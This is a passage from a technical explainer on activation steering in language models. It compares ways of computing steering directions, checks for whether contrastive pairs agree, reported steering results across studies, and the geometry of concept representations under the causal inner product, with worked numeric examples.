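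Braun and colleagues used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B, following earlier work, and layers near the middle are a common choice for models of that size. Davarmanesh and colleagues offer some support for this choice. They counted how often the token they read attended to the instruction significantly more than chance would predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, this count was generally highest in layers 5 to 20 and close to zero in the first and last few. Among larger models, the high counts were mostly in the earlier layers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and in the later layers of two Qwen models, so choosing a middle layer is not a safe rule.

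Some researchers avoid choosing a single layer by adding a separate vector at nearly every layer. In a trial with 25 concepts, this worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, adding vectors at about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and using half of them worked about as well. The vectors come from unsteered runs, but during steering each later layer receives activations that the earlier additions have already changed. A strength that works when steering one layer will therefore usually be too high when steering thirty.

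Successful steering at a layer does not prove that the model stores the concept there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where probing had identified 16 attention heads, small components within the layers, as the location of truthfulness. The evidence from editing those heads appeared very strong, but the claim about location clearly failed.

### Other ways to find a direction

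Subtracting averages is one way to get a direction from two sets of activations. To compare it with others, suppose the mean difference is δ = (1, 1) and, within each set, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, with no correlation between them. The covariance matrix Σ is then diag(4, 0.25).

The first principal component of the paired differences, which is the default in Dialz, is the unit vector w that maximizes Σ (dᵢ · w)², where dᵢ is the difference for pair i. This sum is large if the differences have a large average along w, but also if they vary a lot along w, so the component depends on how the texts are paired. With randomly matched pairs, the variances double to 8 and 0.5, and the first component is roughly (1, 0.13). This is almost entirely along the noisy axis and 38 degrees from the mean difference. If the two texts in each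 pair share the same noise, the noise cancels and the component has the same direction as the mean difference.

Fisher's discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance, which gives Σ⁻¹δ = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). This vector points mostly along the steady axis. Its cosine with (1, 1) is 4.25/(1.41 × 4.01) ≈ 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees. The next table gives each direction's accuracy in separating the two sets, assuming normal distributions and a threshold halfway between the means.

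| Direction | Angle from mean difference | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 0° | 0.97 | 69% |
| First principal component, (1, 0.13) | 38° | 0.57 | 61% |
| Fisher's discriminant, (0.25, 4) | 41° | 2.06 | 85% |

A logistic-regression probe models the probability of the positive value as 1/(1 + exp(−(w · a + b))) for an activation a, using the weights w and constant b that make the observed labels most likely. With enough data, its weights in the example would point in Fisher's direction. In practice there are often fewer texts than numbers per activation (400 against 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), so the estimated covariance has no inverse and the researcher has to penalize large weights. Adding a penalty of 4 to both variances in Fisher's formula gives (0.125, 0.235), only 17 degrees from the mean difference. A stronger penalty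 brings the direction closer to the mean difference.

The recursive feature machine is the newest of these methods. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied it to the activations of language models, and MIT News reported the publication of their work in the journal *Science* in 2026. It alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a predictor of the labels that relies on closeness to the training activations. The closeness of two activations a and b is exp(−√((a − b)ᵀM(a − b))/L), where L is a constant and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards distance. At the start, all directions count equally.
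2. At each training activation, compute the gradient g of the predictor, which is the direction in which its output rises fastest. Average the matrices ggᵀ and use the result as the new M.

After a few rounds, M gives most weight to the directions that affect the prediction. The steering vector is M's top eigenvector, the direction with the most weight. If the predictor were linear, its gradient would be w everywhere, and the method would return the weights of an ordinary probe. The method should therefore have an advantage over such a probe when the relation between activations and labels is nonlinear.

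The recursive feature machine had a modest advantage in detecting concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues tested probes for hallucinated answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Using the best single layer, the recursive feature machine was right 91.6% of the time on one dataset, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression. On a broader dataset, it scored 82.0%, compared with 71.0% for logistic regression.

### Why the best separator need not be the best vector to add

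If the average negative activation in the example is at (0, 0) and the average positive one is at (1, 1), adding the mean difference moves the negative average exactly onto the positive one. A step of the same length along Fisher's direction ends at (0.09, 1.41), which barely changes the first number and overshoots on the second. Raising the first number to 1 would require going to (1, 16), where the second number is 30 standard deviations above its positive average.

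Fisher's discriminant gives the first number little weight because it is noisy, which is sensible for predicting labels. But a number can be noisy because several concepts affect it, and later layers may still use it. If they do, steering has to change it.

Correlated noise causes a further problem. Suppose the concept changes only the first number, so δ = (1, 0), and both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Fisher's direction is then proportional to (1, −0.9). The negative weight helps a classifier, which can use the second number to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it. But adding this direction to an activation also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't change. If that number represents formality, the output becomes less formal.

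Fisher's direction is also a kind of probe, so the side effects of adding it depend on the coordinates used for the activations, which is the drawback described earlier.

### The worst-case argument for the mean difference

Suppose that later layers compute a concept's value from the activations a as β · a + α, where β is a fixed list of weights. Adding a vector u to the activations changes this value by β · u, so the best u of a given length points along β. When β is unknown, as it is in practice, the mean difference is the safest choice, as Nora Belrose showed in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI.

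Her argument makes three assumptions. First, the model reads the concept linearly. Second, its reading predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would, though the labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept. Third, the loss, which measures error, is convex and never rises when a prediction moves towards the correct label, as is true of most losses in common use.

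We first prove that β · δ > 0, where δ is again the mean difference. Suppose β · δ ≤ 0. Then the model's reading would on average be no higher on positive texts than on negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each reading with the average for its group cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both group averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because each one moves towards its correct label or stays the same. The prediction is now a constant, so the original reading was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the second assumption.

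Conversely, any β with β · δ > 0 beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting, so the assumptions permit every direction in that half of the space. If u points anywhere other than along δ, some permitted β has a negative dot product with u, and adding u would move that reading the wrong way. The direction of δ is therefore the only one certain to move every permitted reading the right way.

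In the example, β = (3, −1) is allowed because its dot product with (1, 1) is 2. Adding a vector of length 1 along the mean difference raises the reading along β by 1.41, while adding one along Fisher's direction lowers it by 0.81.

The guarantee behind the word "optimal" covers only the sign of the change, which may be tiny, and it allows for very poor readings of the concept. The weights (3, −1) would classify only about 57% of the example's texts correctly, and a trained model presumably does better on concepts that matter for its predictions. If the model read the concept as well as possible, β would be Fisher's direction, and adding a mean difference of equal length would have only 75% of the effect of adding β. The guarantee also doesn't rule out off-target effects. If the positive texts are longer, adding δ is guaranteed to increase a linear reading of length as well. Later layers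 are not linear, so the result applies at best to small additions. A later EleutherAI post extends the result to erasing a concept from activations.

### How the methods compare in practice

Davarmanesh and colleagues also ran the other methods on their 512 concepts. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Header opens | "assistant" | Header closes | Line break | Chosen per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
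| Mean difference | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| First principal component | 49.1% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 69.7% |
| Recursive feature machine | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |

The choice of token mattered more than the method of computing the vector. Replacing the mean difference with the recursive feature machine at the closing marker gained 7 points, while keeping the mean difference and choosing the token separately for each layer gained 32 points.

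The results only partly fit the theory. Linear regression on two labels gives Fisher's direction, apart from the effect of the penalty on large weights, and it did worst in four of the five columns. But logistic regression, which should have the same problem, did better than the mean difference at all four fixed tokens and worse only with the per-layer choice. The principal component stayed within about a point of the mean difference throughout, as expected if the average difference dominated the variation between pairs.

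Regression can also use graded labels, which the mean difference in its standard form cannot. These are useful because the instruction may affect some prompts strongly and others hardly at all, while ordinary labels are the same for both. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the label 1 with the token's attention to the instruction, which raised linear regression's score from 50.8% to 83.5% and the recursive feature machine's from 78.2% to 94.8%. The new labels don't always help. With the same amount of data, they lowered the recursive feature machine's score from 83.0% to 72.5% on Llama-3.1-70B but raised it from 74.7% to 83.0% on Llama-3.3-70B.

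All these percentages are on the high side because of how the researchers scored the answers. They asked five questions per concept, tried six or more strengths on each, and counted a question as a success if a language-model judge accepted the answer at any strength. If a vector had an independent 20% chance of working at each of six strengths, it would work at one or more of them 74% of the time. This affects every method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Radhakrishnan also co-developed the recursive feature machine, so an independent comparison would be useful.

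AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares such methods with simpler alternatives. It tests steering and concept detection in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For steering, prompting beat every other method and fine-tuning came second. For detection, methods that work on activations, including the mean difference, did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

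The last of these results may be partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose directions from the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name the directions. The autoencoders then steered almost as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting is still ahead in AxBench's own ranking.

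Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Siddique and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for stories and descriptions likely to bring out stereotypes, and a language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, with 10 the most stereotypical. On race, the average was 7.1 with no intervention, 5.0 with a sentence asking for a fair and unbiased answer, and 2.2 with steering. On gender, the prompt and steering were almost level, at 4.5 and 4.3. However, the prompt was a single generic sentence, and in the steered example they print, the model refuses to write the story. Refusals contain few stereotypes, so they may account for part of the low score.

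## Checking that the pairs agree on one direction

Subtracting two averages always produces a vector, even when the pairs have little in common, so the vector alone doesn't show whether the pairs differ in a similar direction. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their mean is (0, 1). Adding this mean to any negative text's vector would not give the vector of its positive counterpart, because each pair differs mostly in the first number, which is positive in two pairs and negative in the other two.

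The differences between pairs can point in different directions because the pairs mix several concepts or because the concept's values lie on a curve. In either case, a few checks that take little compute can reveal the problem before steering.

### Agreement between pairs

The simplest check is the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. In the example, all four cosines are 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Knowing how this cosine depends on the agreement between the pairs helps us judge whether a value like this is high.

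Scale every difference to length 1, call the results d₁ to dₙ, and let c be the average cosine between two different ones. The squared length of their mean m is the sum of all n² dot products, divided by n². In n of these products a difference meets itself, which gives 1, and the other n(n − 1) average c. Therefore

|m|² = (n + n(n − 1)c)/n² = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

The average cosine between the differences and their mean is the average of dᵢ · m divided by |m|, which is (m · m)/|m| = |m|. For large n, this approaches √c. If the differences typically have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the mean. In the example, c is −0.2, and the formula for |m| gives √(0.4/4) ≈ 0.32, as before.

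With few pairs, these cosines are too high, because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. Even if c is 0, the average cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. Projecting each difference onto the mean of the others avoids this problem. Without the first pair, the mean in the example is (−1, 1), and the projection of (3, 1) onto it is −2/√2 ≈ −1.41. The other three pairs give the same negative number, so the pairs don't agree on one direction, even though their cosines with the full mean are positive.

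The projections also need a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so unrelated differences can have large projections by chance. A researcher can pair texts at random, regardless of their concept values, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and project the differences onto the same vector. Most of the real pairs should have larger projections than most of the random ones. Park and colleagues made this comparison for their word pairs.

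### Separation and stability

Separation concerns the two groups of activations, not the individual pairs. Project all activations onto the steering vector and compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projected positive and negative activations, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. This is the gap in standard deviations that was used above to compare classifiers. If both groups are normally distributed, a d′ of 1 allows 69% accuracy and a d′ of 3 allows 93%.

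Agreement depends on how the texts are paired, but separation does not. If the texts cover many topics, agreement can be perfect while separation is poor, because the step from negative to positive is the same within every topic but the activations are widely scattered across topics.

Separation should be measured on texts that weren't used to compute the direction. If all 4,096 numbers of an activation were independent noise of equal size, and 250 texts were labelled positive at random and 250 negative, the two groups would have a d′ of about √(2 × 4,096/250) ≈ 5.7 along their own mean difference, but about 0 on new texts. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

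The last check is whether the vector stops changing as pairs are added. By the same reasoning as above, the cosine between the mean of n pairs and the mean of infinitely many pairs is √(nc/(1 + (n − 1)c)).

| Average cosine between two pairs | Cosine of one pair with the final vector | Cosine of a 10-pair mean with the final vector | Cosine of a 100-pair mean with the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
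| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When the difference vectors from 100 pairs have an average cosine of 0.05 with one another, the steering vector is already fairly stable, but a typical pair's difference is still 77 degrees away from it. A stable steering vector therefore shows that there are enough pairs to estimate it, but the pairs' differences may still point in very different directions.

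Braun ran this check on the 36 sets of behaviour questions mentioned earlier. For most of them, the mean of 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the mean of 500, and with 150 pairs it was above 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. Even with pure noise, the mean of 150 of those pairs would have a cosine of √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 with the mean of all 500. Comparing vectors from two separate halves of the data avoids this overlap.

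### Steering that works on average and fails on many inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed that an average can hide a lot of variation. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. One set tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these differences against strength. If the slope is 1, adding the vector at strength 1 multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e, or about 2.7.

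The slopes varied widely between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the behaviour less likely.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Models were easier to steer when the desired answer had one letter rather than the other, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Suppose a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 0.5 and also raises A relative to B by 1.5. Questions with the desired answer under A then gain 2, those with it under B lose 1, and the average is still 0.5. This would produce the two clusters of slopes that Tan and colleagues saw in some of the less steerable sets. They had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so balancing the letters was necessary but not enough. The favoured letter also differed from set to set, and in many sets the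 answer format left most of the variation unexplained.

The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when the test prompts contained instructions that were absent when the vector was computed. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They suggest that some behaviours could not be steered because the data may be poor or insufficient, the representation may not be linear, or one name may cover several behaviours.

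Vectors also worked better under a new prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts, though the correlation was weak. This pattern is inconvenient because people usually steer to get behaviour that the model does not already show.

### Whether agreement and separation predict success

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations, using 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. About a third of the answers moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours and from 29% to 43% across the seven prompt types.

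Agreement (the average cosine with the mean) and separation (d′) both had statistically significant rank correlations with steering success. Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

We can estimate the typical cosine between a pair's difference and the steering vector from the lengths that Braun reports. For the most steerable behaviours, a single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average. The differences within a set had roughly similar lengths, so the typical cosine is about the inverse of this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours, an angle of about 60 degrees, and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

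Separation is most useful when measured along the vector that will be added. For one of the less steerable behaviours, Braun found that Fisher's discriminant still separated the positive and negative activations completely. This is weak evidence, because 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each can almost always be separated perfectly, whatever their labels. Separation along Fisher's direction also had no significant correlation with separation along the mean difference.

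A single model from 2023 cannot show whether the pattern is general. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the test on six newer models and 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured agreement in the same way, but for separation they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

S = |v|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones),

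where v is the steering vector and the total variance is summed over all the numbers in an activation. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with steerability on held-out questions. Each cell gives the ordinary correlation first and the rank correlation second.

| Model | Agreement | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
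| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.68 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio S the best predictor, but agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in every model. The two measures are closely related. If the noise in the two texts of a pair is independent, the average dot product of two differences is |v|², and the average squared length of one difference is |v|² plus the noise variances of both texts. The average cosine c between two pairs' differences is then roughly S/(1 + S), so an S of 1/3 corresponds to c = 0.25.

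The correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability remained at 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. More elaborate measures of the activations predicted steerability less well. For instance, the number of dimensions that the differences occupy hardly predicted it after controlling for the layer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the measures detect by building artificial activations from a known concept direction plus other directions that served as noise. Both measures correlated strongly with how close the mean difference came to the true direction (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91). But every artificial dataset had a true direction, and a real behaviour may not have one.

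Some of the correlation with steerability may also come from vector length. The slope measures the effect of adding the raw vector, which is short when pairs disagree. A short vector has less effect at the same multiplier even if it points in the right direction. This objection applies less to Braun's finding on reversals, because a vector's length should matter less for the sign of its effect than for the size. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before comparing them would show whether length explains part of the correlation.

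Testing newer models doesn't resolve the problem of the answer format, because all three studies measured changes in the scores of prewritten answers. A vector that raises the score of the letter B may not make a model more short-sighted in a conversation, and none of these results shows whether agreement between the pairs predicts fluent, consistent behaviour over several paragraphs. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Braun acknowledges that the correlations could also have a common cause, as do Bhattarai and Alhanai.

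### When pairs agree but steering fails

Pairs can agree closely because they share a template. In some of Braun's prompt types, each question appeared twice, once after an instruction that encouraged the behaviour and once after an instruction that discouraged it. For all 36 behaviours, vectors from subsets of these pairs had an average cosine of at least 0.96 with the full vector. For one of the three least steerable behaviours, the average was 0.99, compared with 0.19 for pairs that differed only in the answer. The agreement was probably this high because every difference contained the same change from one fixed instruction to another, and it did not make steering more reliable.

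Braun found that the prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, and concluded that the cause is how the model represents the behaviour, which better training data cannot fix. The evidence does not establish this, because all seven prompt types used the same questions, and questions that describe a behaviour badly would cause trouble under every prompt.

The pairs may also agree on a direction that has little effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, and measures how often the correct next token gets the highest score. Across 24 concepts with two values each, a concept's highest rate in any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-8B, a concept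 about continents had a rate of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers had rates below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

In each of five other tasks, a small trained network recovered the correct answers for more than 70% of prompts from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens recovered none of them, and steering at that layer had no effect. The layer contained the information, but not in a form that adding a mean difference could use.

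The logit-lens check suits concepts that a single next word can express. Billa measured success by the probability of that word, which favours late layers, where the model's output is nearly determined. It is less clear that the check would help with a trait such as sycophancy. For steering refusals in a small Llama model, Billa reports good separation at the middle layer rather than a high logit-lens score.

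### Why pairs should agree at all

Queen minus king is parallel to woman minus man, even though language models aren't trained to make it so. The best available explanation starts from which words occur together. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) treat each word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. They assume that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near that word.

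Let M(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, divided by what it would be if they were unrelated. The assumption is that M(i, j) is a product with one factor per attribute, and that each factor depends only on the two words' values of that attribute. As an example, let the factor for royalty be 1.8 if both words are royal or both are common, and 0.2 otherwise. Let the factor for gender be 1.5 if the genders match and 0.5 if they don't. King and queen then have M = 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The full table is:

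| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Dividing the row for queen by the row for king gives (1/3, 3, 1/3, 3), and dividing the row for woman by the row for man gives exactly the same. The royalty factor cancels because the two words in each pair share it. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences, so

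log M(queen, j) − log M(king, j) = log M(woman, j) − log M(man, j) for every word j.

The logarithm is essential because without it, the differences between the rows are (−1.8, 1.8, −0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2, −1.8, 1.8), which have a cosine of only 0.22.

Suppose an embedding model gives each word i a vector wᵢ and each neighbouring word j a vector cⱼ, such that wᵢ · cⱼ = log M(i, j). The equation above implies that (w_queen − w_king − w_woman + w_man) · cⱼ = 0 for every j. If the vectors cⱼ span the space, the vector in parentheses must be zero, so w_queen − w_king = w_woman − w_man.

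Earlier proofs reached similar conclusions from different conditions. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) requires, among other things, that a particular co-occurrence statistic be equal for all pairs in the analogy, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives explicit error terms for imperfect cases. Korchinski and colleagues add a reason for the ratios to match and a model simple enough to show what happens when the assumptions are relaxed.

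The parallel differences survived random noise in the table, the removal of 85% of the words (which deletes over 97% of the entries), and the deletion of every entry that linked the two words of a pair, such as king and queen. With real word counts from Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that this last deletion barely reduced accuracy on analogies. The rest of the vocabulary therefore determines the gender direction, whether or not "king" and "queen" appear together. Embeddings built from logarithms also solved more of the Wikipedia analogies than those built from M itself, as the theory predicts.

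The argument also applies to the final activation h of a language model, because the log odds of two next tokens y and z are h · (u(y) − u(z)). Suppose changing a concept's value always shifts the log odds of any given y and z by the same amount, whatever else the text contains. Then the dot product of h₁ − h₀ with u(y) − u(z) is the same for every pair of texts. If the vectors u(y) − u(z) span the activation space, every pair of texts must give the same h₁ − h₀. This reasoning doesn't cover earlier layers, where most steering takes place.

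The independence assumption is also clearly false for many concepts. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in hierarchies. The assumption nearly holds for gender, because changing a male subject to a female one makes "she" more likely in almost any sentence. It fails for political leaning, which changes different words depending on the topic. This may be why the left-minus-right differences described earlier agreed so poorly.

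## Measuring the angle between two concepts

In the three-number model, the gender and language vectors were 90 degrees apart in one set of coordinates and 45 degrees apart in another, although the outputs were identical. An angle between concepts therefore means little without a reason to prefer one way of measuring it. Park and colleagues proposed such a reason in the 2024 ICML paper that defined concepts and causal separability. Their theory covers the model's last step, which takes the dot product of the final activation h with every token's unembedding vector u.

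### Reading a concept and changing it

At this step a concept such as gender has two representations, one among the output words and one among the contexts.

The unembedding representation comes from the words. Suppose u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and the differences for all similar pairs are positive multiples of one vector r. Then r is the unembedding representation of gender, or its reading vector for short. For any such pair y₀ and y₁, the softmax gives

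log [P(y₁)/P(y₀)] = h · (u(y₁) − u(y₀)) = α (h · r),

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi" may change at different rates, but both depend on the activation only through h · r. This is why r reads the concept. A trained probe reads it too, but may also pick up correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a gender probe could give some weight to language, while a vector computed from matched word pairs would not.

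The embedding representation of gender comes from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with final activations h₀ and h₁. A female next word must be more likely after the second context. Once the gender of the next word is known, the probabilities of the values of any concept causally separable from gender must also be the same in both contexts. If h₁ − h₀ is a positive multiple of one vector s for all such pairs, s is the embedding representation and an ideal steering vector for the final activation.

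To see why, let W be gender and Z be language, and apply the log-odds formula to both contexts. The odds of "queen" against "king" rise from h₀ to h₁, so s_W · r_W > 0. The odds of "roi" against "king" stay the same, so s_W · r_Z = 0. Adding c times s_W to any activation therefore has these effects, where α and α′ belong to the two word pairs:

- The log odds of "queen" against "king" change by αc (s_W · r_W), which is positive when c is positive.
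- The log odds of "roi" against "king" change by α′c (s_W · r_Z) = 0.

Adding the reading vector r_W instead would change the second log odds by α′c (r_W · r_Z), which is zero only if the two reading vectors are perpendicular.

For example, let the reading vectors be r_W = (1, 0) for gender and r_Z = (0.6, 0.8) for language. Their ordinary cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The steering vector for gender must have a dot product of zero with (0.6, 0.8) and a positive dot product with (1, 0), so it is (1, −0.75) or a positive multiple of it. The table shows how much each word's score changes when we add either vector.

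| Word | Unembedding vector | Adding r_W = (1, 0) | Adding s_W = (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| reine | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

Both vectors multiply the odds of "queen" against "king" by e, or about 2.7. The reading vector also multiplies the odds of "roi" against "king" by 1.8, while the steering vector does not change them.

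The steering vector and the reading vector for gender are 37 degrees apart. This angle grows as the reading vectors of the two concepts get closer. If the cosine between those reading vectors were 0.99, the angle would be 82 degrees. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves more generally that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

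These results concern the odds between two matched words, not the probability of either. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* points out that an unrelated word can gain probability even when those odds match the prediction, and proposes dual steering to address this.

### Why the cosine depends on the coordinates

Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector b. Replace every unembedding vector u with Au + b and every final activation h with A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new scores are

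(A⁻ᵀh) · (Au + b) = h · u + (A⁻ᵀh) · b.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and every output probability stays the same. But the reading vectors become Ar_W and Ar_Z, and the angle between them usually changes.

In the example, let A have the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Then r_W is still (1, 0), but r_Z becomes (0, 1), so the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0. The activation (1, 2) becomes (1, 2.2), and its dot products with the reading vectors are 1 and 2.2 both before and after the change. Other matrices can give any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

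The training objective depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so its value is the same for all of these versions. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines to be meaningful.

The angle also depends on whether one compares steering vectors or reading vectors. In the original coordinates, the steering vector for language is (0, 1.25), and its cosine with the steering vector for gender is −0.6. The two steering vectors therefore point in opposing directions, while the reading vectors for the same concepts point in similar ones, even though the concepts vary freely. However, the dot product of a steering vector with a reading vector is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates alters the two vectors in ways that cancel.

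In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) demonstrated the effect on two small image classifiers by multiplying a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix and adjusting the next set of weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same. The cosine between two images' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a network that recognised handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one that classified photographs. In both networks, roughly eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest afterwards. The size of these changes depends on the matrix chosen, so they don't measure how misleading cosines are in a typical analysis.

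### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Every inner product has the form ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix for which xᵀMx is positive unless x is zero. For the ordinary dot product, M is the identity matrix I.

Park and colleagues choose M on the principle that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. An inner product is causal if r_WᵀMr_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. The right angle between gender and language is therefore a requirement imposed on the geometry, not something discovered in the model. Whether one M can meet this requirement for all the pairs at once remains to be discovered.

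If it can, Mr_W is the steering vector for W. Its dot product with r_W is positive and its dot product with r_Z is zero for every separable Z, as a steering vector requires. In d dimensions, these conditions fix its direction if there are d − 1 such concepts whose reading vectors, together with r_W, span the space. This result is useful because matched words are much easier to find than contexts that differ in exactly one concept.

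M can be found from d concepts that are causally separable from one another. Their reading vectors, scaled to length 1 under M, form the columns of a matrix G. The requirement becomes GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the rows of GGᵀ are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the rows of M are (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying M by r_W gives (1, −0.75), the steering vector found earlier. The inner product of the two reading vectors under M is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, as required.

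An activation in the smallest LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 numbers, so this method would need 4,096 separable concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about the vocabulary. If you draw a token at random, with every token equally likely, its value of s_W · u should be uncorrelated with its value of s_Z · u. Learning that a random word is French, for example, tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Writing C for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, we get

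0 = Cov(s_W · u, s_Z · u) = s_WᵀCs_Z = r_WᵀMCMr_Z.

Since this holds for every pair of columns in G, the matrix GᵀMCMG is diagonal. Calling it D⁻¹ and substituting M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ gives C = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity, then C = GGᵀ and M = C⁻¹. This is the practical choice:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y.

This calculation requires only the model's unembedding vectors. In the four-word example, C is GGᵀ/4, so C⁻¹ is 4M and gives the same angles as M.

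This rule applies to reading vectors. Because s = C⁻¹r, the matching rule for steering vectors is xᵀCy, without the inverse. In the example, the two steering vectors have an inner product of 0 under xᵀCy. Using C⁻¹ instead of C would wrongly give them a cosine of −0.88.

### What the practical choice assumes

Requiring right angles leaves the d diagonal entries of D undetermined. Each entry is the inverse of how much a concept's score varies across the vocabulary. Setting D to the identity treats all the concepts in G as varying equally, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for this choice.

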